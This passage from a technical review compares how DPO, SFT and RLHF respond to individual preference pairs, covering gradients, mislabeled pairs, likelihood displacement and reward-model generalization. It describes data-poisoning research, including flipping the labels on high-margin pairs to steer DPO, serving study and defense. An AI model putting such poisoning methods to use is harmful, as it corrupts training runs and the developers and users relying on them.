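Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study sensitivity by asking how many comparisons someone would have to add to the dataset for training to end up close to a chosen target policy. If more comparisons are needed, each one has less influence. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to move, relative to RLHF, as the target gets farther from the reference policy. That would be an important difference between the methods, so its source is worth checking.

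They use log-linear policies and linear reward models, with the regularizers from the last two columns of the $\beta$ table. Let $D$ be the distance between the target's parameters and the reference policy's, and let $\bar n$ be the number of comparisons already in the dataset. If the policy has to match the target almost exactly, the number of added comparisons that DPO requires is at least about

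$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,D^2 - \bar n$$

For RLHF, they show that about $(\lambda\|\omega\|^2 + 2\bar n\|\omega\|)/0.28$ pairs are always enough, where $\omega$ are the reward weights that produce the target policy. The ratio of the two bounds grows with $D$.

The lower bound for DPO is often uninformative, because it is negative whenever $\bar n$ exceeds the first term. With $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 existing comparisons, it becomes informative only when $D$ exceeds 53, and a smaller $\lambda$ raises that threshold. Features here have length at most 1, so a distance of 53 can change the log-odds between two answers by as much as 106. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous for nearby targets or large datasets, but argue that the targets of interest usually differ a great deal from the reference policy. That argument seems optimistic for datasets with tens of thousands of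 pairs.

The ratio is also bounded, because a target far from the reference policy requires large reward weights too. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, then $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, which has size $\beta D$. With no existing data, $D$ cancels and the ratio is $1/\beta^2$ at every distance. With existing data, the ratio rises with distance and levels off at $1/\beta^2$.

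That ceiling suggests that the difference comes from the regularizers. RLHF's regularizer pulls the reward weights towards zero, and DPO's pulls the policy's parameters towards $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. A reward of zero everywhere leaves the policy at the reference, so both pull towards the same policy, but with different strength. Because the two sets of weights differ by a factor of $\beta$, a given $\lambda$ on the policy's parameters has the same effect as $\lambda/\beta^2$ on the reward weights. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's regularizer is effectively 100 times as strong. This is also why the last two columns of the $\beta$ table diverge. They would match if the RLHF regularizer were multiplied by $1/\beta^2$.

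So the theorem is correct, but it compares a strongly regularized method with a weakly regularized one, which gives little support for calling DPO inherently more stable. Without the extra regularizer, the lower bound for DPO disappears. If a single comparison were then added to an empty dataset, neither method would have a finite optimum, because the pair would be unanimous.

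## Gradients: how hard each loss pulls on one example

The exact solutions describe where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier, so the finished model also depends on how strongly each pair moved it during training. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss on a handful of examples, and that distance depends on the learning rate. The gradient of the loss on one pair therefore gives the direction and strength of that pair's pull at that step.

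### One step under each method

For SFT on the chosen answer, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The right-hand side has no multiplier, so every chosen answer has the same weight, 1. The gradient still shrinks as the model learns. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single training steps change a network's predictions, shows this for the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If the model gives the next token of the chosen answer a probability of $p$, a training step raises that token's logit in proportion to $1-p$.

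Suppose the five career suggestions total 60 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1, or a probability of 0.37. Under SFT, the push on each token starts at 0.63 and shrinks only because the answer becomes more likely, falling to 0.1 when each token's probability reaches 0.9.

The gradients for the reward model and for DPO have the same shape as each other:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_R = -\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

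$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the reward difference in the first line and the DPO margin in the second. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. In DPO, the reference policy appears only inside $m$, so it affects the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction.

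| Method | What the pair acts on | Effect of a step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | Raises the chosen answer | 1 |
| Reward model | Reward model | Raises the chosen score, lowers the rejected one | $\sigma(-m)$ |
| DPO | Policy | Raises the chosen answer, lowers the rejected one | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| PPO | Policy, through scores only | Depends on which answers the policy writes | None of its own |

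A pair's weight matters mainly in relation to the other pairs in the same run. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight in the first DPO step is 0.05, against 1 for SFT. This doesn't make SFT twenty times as sensitive to a pair, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each method, and the usual optimizers for language models, such as Adam and RMSprop, divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels any factor common to all pairs.

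### A wrong label pulls harder as training goes on

DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The weight is the same whether the label is correct or incorrect, and whether the rejected answer is plausible or so absurd that the model would never write it, because the margin measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference.

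The weights then spread out. In the worked example from the first section, the career suggestions have a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38. A correctly labeled pair that has reached a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.018, while a mislabeled pair at −4 has a weight of 0.982, about 55 times as much. If 10% of the pairs are mislabeled and have a margin of −4, and the rest have a margin of 4, the mislabeled pairs account for 86% of the total weight.

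A mislabeled pair's margin reaches −4 because of training on similar pairs. A step on one pair also changes the margins of other pairs, in proportion to how well their gradients line up. When most of the similar pairs are correctly labeled, together they push the mislabeled pair's margin below zero, and its weight climbs towards 1. If training goes on long enough for the network to memorize the wrong label, the margin turns positive and the weight drops sharply. A mislabeled pair that resembles nothing else in the data may be memorized without its margin first being pushed below zero. One pair's pull can thus rise and fall within a single run, so ranking pairs by their pull after one pass through the data may give a different order than ranking them after three.

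The higher weight on dissenting labels also lets a minority of votes balance the majority. With eight votes for one answer and two for the other, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$. Each of the eight votes then has a weight of 0.2 and each of the two has a weight of 0.8, so both sides pull with a total of 1.6. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that, when answers can move independently, a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often under the true preferences than the model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often.

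For pairs with correct labels, the weight slows the margin's growth as the margin gets larger. Suppose one pair trains alone under plain gradient descent, and the gradient of its margin keeps a constant length. Reaching a margin of 4 takes about 21 times as many steps as reaching a margin of 1, and doubling the number of steps after that adds only 0.7 to the margin. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, in which every pair keeps pulling at full strength, and found that it could cause the language model to degenerate.

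Low-margin pairs get the strongest updates. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes them as cases where the policy performs poorly, which is true of some, while others are pairs the labeler got wrong. Because the loss does not separate the two, several altered losses change the weight.

$\beta$ enters the DPO gradient twice, as a factor in front and inside the margin $m$. For a pair whose log-probability ratios differ by 10 in favor of the chosen answer, $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 1 and an overall factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ of 0.027, while $\beta = 1$ gives a margin of 10 and a factor of 0.00005. If the ratios differ by 10 in the wrong direction, the factors are 0.073 and almost exactly 1. A large $\beta$ therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the policy gets wrong. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* puts the turning point at a margin of zero,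 above which a larger $\beta$ weakens the update. The exact turning point is a margin of about 1.28, because below that the factor in front has the greater effect.

Su and colleagues conclude that DPO converges faster with a smaller $\beta$, and also with pairs that already have large margins in the right direction. Their proof bounds the size of the gradient from above, but a small gradient can mean that the loss is flat rather than that training is nearly done. In the ten-comparison example, a smaller $\beta$ flattened the loss and moved the optimum further away. Pairs with large positive margins also have small gradients, but only because they have almost stopped moving the policy.

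### How a comparison reaches the policy under PPO

A PPO step makes an answer that the policy has written more likely if its score is above average and less likely if it is below. Apart from the limits that PPO places on the size of each update, the step follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $A(x,y)$, the advantage, is the answer's score after the KL penalty, minus the average for that prompt. The chosen answer, the rejected answer and the label appear nowhere in this expression.

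Say that a comparison changed the reward model's score for each answer $y$ by $\delta(y)$, with an average of $\bar\delta$ over the answers that the policy writes. The step then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\delta(y) - \bar\delta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average drops out because probabilities add up to 1, so the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own answers is zero. Suppose training on the career pair made the reward model add 0.1 to any answer with specific suggestions. If half of the policy's answers to some prompt have them, those answers gain 0.05 relative to the average and the others lose 0.05. If all of the policy's answers have them, the pair has no effect on that prompt. The original five suggestions had a log-probability of −60, or a probability of about $10^{-26}$, so the policy will practically never write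 those exact words, and the pair's effect depends on how the reward model generalizes from them to other answers.

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ doesn't apply in the PPO stage either. A pair with a reward difference of 4 has almost stopped training the reward model, but a score gap of 4 between two kinds of answer still makes PPO push the policy strongly towards the higher-scoring kind. In DPO, a pair with a margin of 4 barely moves the policy any more.

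In DPO, a mislabeled pair at −4 keeps pulling the policy towards the worse answer at nearly full strength for as long as training lasts. In RLHF, the same pair pulls just as hard on the reward model, but the reward model has finished training by the time PPO starts, and its scores favor the better answer. The wrong label then only makes the gap between the two scores smaller than it would have been. The equivalence results prove that the two methods can still end at the same optimum, but they get there by different steps.

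One result on poisoning is consistent with this. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made label flips far more effective against DPO by flipping the pairs with the largest margins under a cleanly trained policy. Earlier work that they cite gained nothing against PPO by choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps.

### Does the rejected answer dominate?

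The bracket in the DPO gradient contains one term for each answer, with opposite signs and the same weight. Many papers nevertheless argue that the rejected answer dominates. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an influential theoretical case for this, without experiments, in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They differentiated the loss with respect to $x_1$, the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference, and $x_2$, the same quantity for the rejected answer. In magnitude, the derivative for the chosen answer is $x_2/x_1$ times the derivative for the rejected one. This ratio falls as training raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, so they conclude that DPO suppresses bad answers faster than it promotes good ones. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives an example with a uniform reference, in which the chosen answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the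 signal on the rejected answer is five times as strong.

These derivatives are with respect to probabilities, but an optimizer changes parameters. In a simplified model where each answer has its own logit, a DPO step raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, $\delta$. This is a theorem in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025), although the paper also argues that DPO is unbalanced. In the *AdaDPO* example, a small step raises the chosen answer's probability by $0.092\,\delta$ and lowers the rejected answer's by $0.022\,\delta$. The first change is about four times as large because a given change in a logit has more effect on a larger probability. In log-probability, the two changes are nearly equal in size, at $+0.92\,\delta$ and $-1.08\,\delta$.

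The size of the supposed imbalance is another reason for doubt. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 4, the factor $x_1/x_2$ is $e^{40}$, or more than $10^{17}$, and a training step can't realistically treat the two answers that unevenly. For a mislabeled pair with a negative margin, the factor is below 1, so the derivative for the chosen answer is larger.

In a related argument, *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) writes the rejected answer's gradient as $\nabla\pi/\pi$ and warns that it becomes extremely large as $\pi$ approaches zero. But $\nabla\pi$ generally shrinks along with $\pi$. The quotient equals $\nabla \log \pi$, whose component for any one logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

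A milder asymmetry remains. The two pushes are equal when both answers share the same context, which for a language model means up to the first token where they differ. After that, each token has its own context and a push of size $1-p$, upward in the chosen answer and downward in the rejected one. Late in training, a chosen token might have a probability of 0.9 and a push of 0.1, while a rejected token has a probability of 0.05 and a push of 0.95. As training succeeds, the push on the chosen answer shrinks and the push on the rejected one grows, so only the shared weight $\sigma(-m)$ limits the push on the rejected answer.

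*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, argues that this weight often restrains the gradient too little when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on Pythia-410M, a small open model, disproportionately suppressed answers that were already improbable. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes DPO's failure to raise the chosen answer's probability to the dominance of the rejected answer, and limits the rejected answer's influence. *AdaDPO* rightly distinguishes this imbalance from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer's probability falls.

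Ma and colleagues also argue that the imbalance makes DPO more sensitive to noisy labels than PPO, but their argument is weak. Their stand-in for PPO is a loss whose derivatives with respect to the two answers' *probabilities* are equal and opposite. The reward model's derivatives are equal and opposite with respect to its *scores*, but so are DPO's with respect to its implicit rewards, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Their inequality also implies that, after rescaling, label noise adds at least as much variance to the stand-in's updates as to DPO's, yet they interpret this as a sign that PPO's updates are better concentrated.

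### Does the quality of the rejected answer matter?

Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that developers don't need to choose rejected answers with special care, despite the strong push on them. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through SFT, and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. They then ran DPO on different combinations of these answers. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended conversation. The starting model scored 12.7.

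| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the worst rejected answers with good ones lowered the score by 2.9 points, and replacing the best chosen answers with poor ones lowered it by 10.7. In a further test, Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected answers, to widen or narrow the quality gap between them and the chosen ones. This changed the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

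They also explain why rejected answers can drop out of the gradient almost entirely. Suppose the chosen answers stay fixed and each rejected answer is newly sampled from the current policy. While the margins stay near zero, every pair has a weight of about 0.5, and the rejected half of the gradient averages to zero for the same reason that a uniform change in scores has no effect in PPO. This leaves the SFT gradient times $\beta/2$, plus a small pull towards the reference policy. When they tried this, DPO scored 19.0 on Open Assistant 2 and 37.6 on UltraFeedback, compared with 18.7 and 35.8 for further SFT on the same chosen answers.

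Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, reached the opposite view with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They trained on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. In one setup, the dataset's answer was the chosen one and the model's own answer was the rejected one, which is close to the arrangement that Pan and colleagues analyzed. DPO raised the total score over nine benchmarks by 2.3, 7.9 and 4.8 points on the three datasets, while further SFT raised it by 1.1, 1.0 and 3.7. They credit the rejected answers for the difference. For two of the three datasets, that difference is only about one point across all nine benchmarks, so the two groups' results disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

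Their better evidence comes from turning the mistakes in rejected answers into extra questions and answers, mostly with a language model's help, and running plain SFT on the result. This gained 14.4, 16.2 and 18.7 points. Rejected answers can evidently hold useful information, at least once their mistakes are spelled out.

These results are consistent with a large gradient on the rejected answer, because pushing an answer down makes it less likely but gives the model little guidance about what to write instead. The model depends on the chosen answers for that. Both sets of experiments replaced thousands of answers at once, in pairs that were meant to be in the right order, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a single pair or a wrong label.

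### What a single step leaves out

Effects that are small in one step can build up over many. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* argues that a one-step analysis of whole answers is often enough for SFT, but that DPO requires following the effects across examples and epochs (full passes through the data). When the chosen and rejected answers compete in one context, a single step leaves the rest of the distribution roughly balanced. The thesis tests whether this holds over more steps with a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random sequences as the chosen and rejected answers. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Training on both, with equal and opposite strength, concentrated the predictions on a few tokens, which the single-step calculation had not predicted.

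The stopping time can change the sign of an effect. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked log-probabilities during DPO and found that the chosen answer's rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. Training on these pairs would therefore seem to make the chosen answers more likely if measured early, but less likely if measured after a longer run.

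Pairs also compensate for one another. Deleting one of the eight majority votes in the ten-vote example immediately removes a pull of 0.2. As the margin falls, the weight of each remaining majority vote rises from 0.2 to 0.22 and the weight of each dissenting vote drops from 0.8 to 0.78, at which point the two sides balance again. The deleted vote's gradient gives the initial change in pull, but not how far the margin eventually moves.

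## Side effects: how one pair changes answers it does not contain

Training on the career pair changes the probabilities of more than the five suggestions and the platitudes. Because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers, a step on this pair also changes the probabilities of other answers to the same prompt and of answers to prompts unrelated to careers. If a user never sends that exact prompt, the pair affects the answers they get only through these side effects.

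The algorithm determines how a pair's side effects spread. In SFT and DPO, they spread directly through the policy's parameters. In RLHF, they spread through the reward model's scores for other answers, and affect the policy only when it generates such answers during PPO.

For the direct route, Ren and Sutherland split the effect of one training step into three factors, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to study models that refuse harmless requests. If the model takes a small step on prompt $x$ and answer $y$, its next-token predictions for another prompt $x'$ change by about

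$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. $K$ measures how much the logits for the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way, and $A$ converts a change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. At a given moment in training, the choice between SFT and DPO changes only $G$. The current network determines which prompts are neighbors of the career prompt, and the loss determines only the gradient passed on to them.

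### One pair alone and in a batch

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured such effects for whole answers. They took 64 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer from ChatGPT, and added two more answers to each prompt. One was the chosen answer lightly reworded with synonyms and changed punctuation, and the other was unlike either answer in the pair.

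In the first test, each DPO step used a single pair and started from the same model. The step made the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and it hardly changed the probability of the unrelated answer. The reworded answer also became noticeably more probable, although it was not in the pair. In the second test, one step on all the pairs together made many of the chosen answers *less* probable.

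To first order, the effect of training on a batch is the sum of the effects of training on each pair alone. Each pair pushes its own chosen answer up, but dozens of other pairs also push that answer slightly, and their small pushes can add up to more than the pair's own. Kim and colleagues call this semantic spillover. Their isolated test could not have detected it, because they measured each pair's effect only on answers to its own prompt. A pair that looks harmless in that test can still help push down answers to other prompts.

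### Likelihood displacement

Nothing in the DPO loss prevents such a fall. In the worked example from the first section, the policy gave the five suggestions a log-probability of −58 and the platitudes −53, for a margin of 0.5. If both fell by 20, to −78 and −73, the margin would still be 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss stays the same when the probabilities of all the dataset's answers to a prompt shrink by a common factor and the freed probability goes to any other answers. PPO has some protection because it samples from the policy. If probability moves to a bad answer, that answer starts to appear in the samples and the reward model scores it.

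Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the initial SFT stage, or interference between many examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues showed that it occurs even without such interference. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table gives the chosen token's probability at the start of training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

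| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (lower case) |

The last row is benign, since the model still agrees. In the others, a single correctly labeled pair made the opposite answer more likely.

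These side effects come from how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so every other token's logit rises or falls depending on how closely its vector aligns with that difference.

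Suppose the token vectors had just two components, negativity and emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1, 1) and Yes at (−1, −1). Subtracting Never from No gives (0, −1). Their shared negativity cancels, so the training step moves the hidden state only away from emphasis. If the hidden state moves by that amount, the logit of No does not change, the logit of Never falls by 1 and the logit of Yes rises by 1. Starting from probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, No falls to 0.65, Never falls to 0.015 and Yes rises to 0.33. The odds of No over Never have nearly tripled, so the loss has fallen as intended. Training also updates the token vectors, which raises No directly, so displacement occurs only where the effect through the hidden state is stronger.

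For longer answers, the hidden states at each token matter as well. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over all positions in the chosen answer and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training. In current models, nearly all of the hidden states point in broadly similar directions, so a rejected answer that is longer than the chosen one tends to raise the score.

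To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking and trained on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the answers and the inner product of their final hidden states, did not predict the fall. The test validates the score for groups, but the single-prompt runs are better evidence about individual pairs.

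Differences in setup may explain why those runs seem to conflict with the isolated updates of Kim and colleagues, where the chosen answer's probability rose. Kim and colleagues took one step on long answers meant to contrast with each other. Razin and colleagues trained for many steps, often on near-synonyms, and an earlier round of SFT had already given the chosen token a probability of at least 0.65, which left it little room to rise.

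### Refusal data that reduced refusals

In the same paper, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers were the same kind, a reward model picked the winner.

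DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In those pairs, as with No and Never, the two answers were similar in meaning, and training moved probability away from both.

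Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and both lowered the refusal rate. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, training raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered the rate.

When Razin and colleagues broke the ties at random, the results were similar. So the refusal rate depended much more on whether pairs of refusals were in the data than on which refusal the label favored. For side effects of this kind, deleting a pair can have a larger effect than flipping its label, whereas in the exact solutions flipping had the larger effect.

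These conditions are also unusually bad. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO regularly improves general instruction following, so displacement must often be benign. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found performance drops on mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and probability that leaves one correct answer has few others to move to.

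### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identified another way for probability to end up outside the pair, which they named the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes their finding as follows: DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one in which the model is already most confident.

Pushing down a token that is already improbable can shift probability from other tokens to the most likely one. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token reduces its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and the last is rejected. A step of size 2 changes them to about 0.77, 0.16, 0.07 and 0.0005. The most likely token gains 0.17, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, since the rejected token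 started at only 0.01. If the rejected token had been the one at 0.60, the other three would all have gained probability.

The push on the chosen answer offsets this only in the text before the two answers diverge. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes the squeezing effect to pairs whose rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model would hardly ever write.

Even a pair of very different answers can therefore cause squeezing if the rejected one is improbable enough. The effect on the chosen answer depends on whether it is the model's most probable answer. If a person or a stronger model wrote it, it probably isn't, and some of its probability may shift to the answer the model was already most likely to give.

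### Holding the chosen answer in place

A common remedy is to add an SFT term, which makes the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$. This term penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more.

The anchor acts on the chosen answers, so side effects elsewhere are still possible. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by answer length, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Over eight runs, the chosen answers stayed close to their starting probability, and at least 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected answers. Yuan then ran tests on three tasks.

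| Task | Pairs of this kind in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | None | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a structured tool call | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | None | 93.8% | 63.6% |

On the sorting task, the model began inventing category names such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Most of the training pairs favored long analytical answers, while the sorting task calls for a single label, and Yuan suspects that this mismatch contributed to the problem. But the extraction task also had no training pairs, and performance on it barely changed. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term, so the damage could come from the push on the rejected answers, the push on the chosen ones or the SFT term itself.

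*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss instead. The paper shows that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty for diverging from the reference policy covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy for that version gives every answer in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability.

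Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that removes this incentive. Write $\rho$ for an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The DPO margin is $\beta(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)$, and SquaredPO replaces it with

$$\beta\left(\frac{\log \rho_w}{\rho_w} - \frac{\log \rho_l}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Dividing by $\rho$ makes further decreases count for more as an answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen answer at its reference probability, DPO reaches a margin of 4 only when the rejected answer is $e^{40}$ times less likely than before. SquaredPO reaches the same margin when it is about 15 times less likely, so the pair stops pushing the rejected answer down much sooner. The loss also does little to raise the chosen answer's probability, because $\log \rho_w / \rho_w$ peaks at $\rho_w = e$ and then declines.

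Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. With a small Qwen model and UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% and 1.64%, so the gap between the two methods was still large even though DPO's share was much lower.

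After one epoch, the DPO model's summaries beat the starting model's 51.8% of the time, but after four epochs they did so only 34.7% of the time. SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided the collapse but barely improved on the starting model. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings, so tuning might improve its results.

Some reports of displacement use a looser definition. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, describes DPO's chosen reward as rising briefly and then declining to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means the chosen answer is still more probable than under the reference policy, so this decline is not yet displacement by the definition of Razin and colleagues.

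### How far a reward model carries one comparison

In RLHF, the first link in the chain is what a comparison does to the scores of answers that the reward model has never seen. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked this out for an explicit reward model and for the implicit reward in DPO, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To keep the formulas readable they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the last layer. One step on a pair then changes the explicit score of any other answer $y'$ to any prompt $x'$ by

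$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after the whole answer. The score rises if the new answer's representation is closer to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. The words themselves appear nowhere in the formula. Since hidden states largely encode meaning, five specific suggestions in other words should gain about as much as the originals.

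The corresponding formula for DPO compares the two answers token by token. The new answer gains probability where it has the same token as the chosen one in a similar context. It tends to lose probability where it has a different token that would have fitted equally well, because raising the probability of the chosen token leaves less for the alternatives. In the extreme case, the answers are single tokens that never occur in training. If the hidden states are fixed, DPO leaves the vectors of these tokens unchanged, so it can't alter the ranking of any two of them. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO's accuracy on such pairs stays at 50% however long training lasts.

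Their simplest experiment trained the models to prefer agreement with a statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing answers. The explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases that used different words, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so DPO had moved the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues' reworded answers rose because they kept most of the original tokens.

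On real datasets the difference is smaller, and the explicit model does not always do better. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each ranked an unseen pair correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
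| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a somewhat different pattern in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The two kinds of reward did equally well on unseen pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons, though the average gap was only 3 percentage points and the largest was 7. Most of these other datasets were chat or summarization, so the results don't contradict the advantage that DPO showed on mathematics and code. The two papers agree most on new answers to familiar kinds of prompt, which are also what a reward model scores in PPO.

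These accuracies describe whole datasets, but the formulas also apply to a single pair, and they imply that it affects different answers under each method. A comparison used to train a reward model affects answers with similar meaning, fairly predictably, whereas in DPO it affects answers with similar wording and may push a paraphrase in the wrong direction.

A pair's wide effect on other answers helps only if its label is right. If the labeler had marked the platitudes as better by mistake, the bracket in the explicit formula would change sign, and the reward model would give lower scores to specific suggestions in any wording, for any prompt where the representations line up. PPO would then pass the mistake on to the policy. Under DPO, the same mistake would mostly affect answers that share tokens with the pair. Razin and colleagues did not test wrong labels, so this is an inference from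 their formula.

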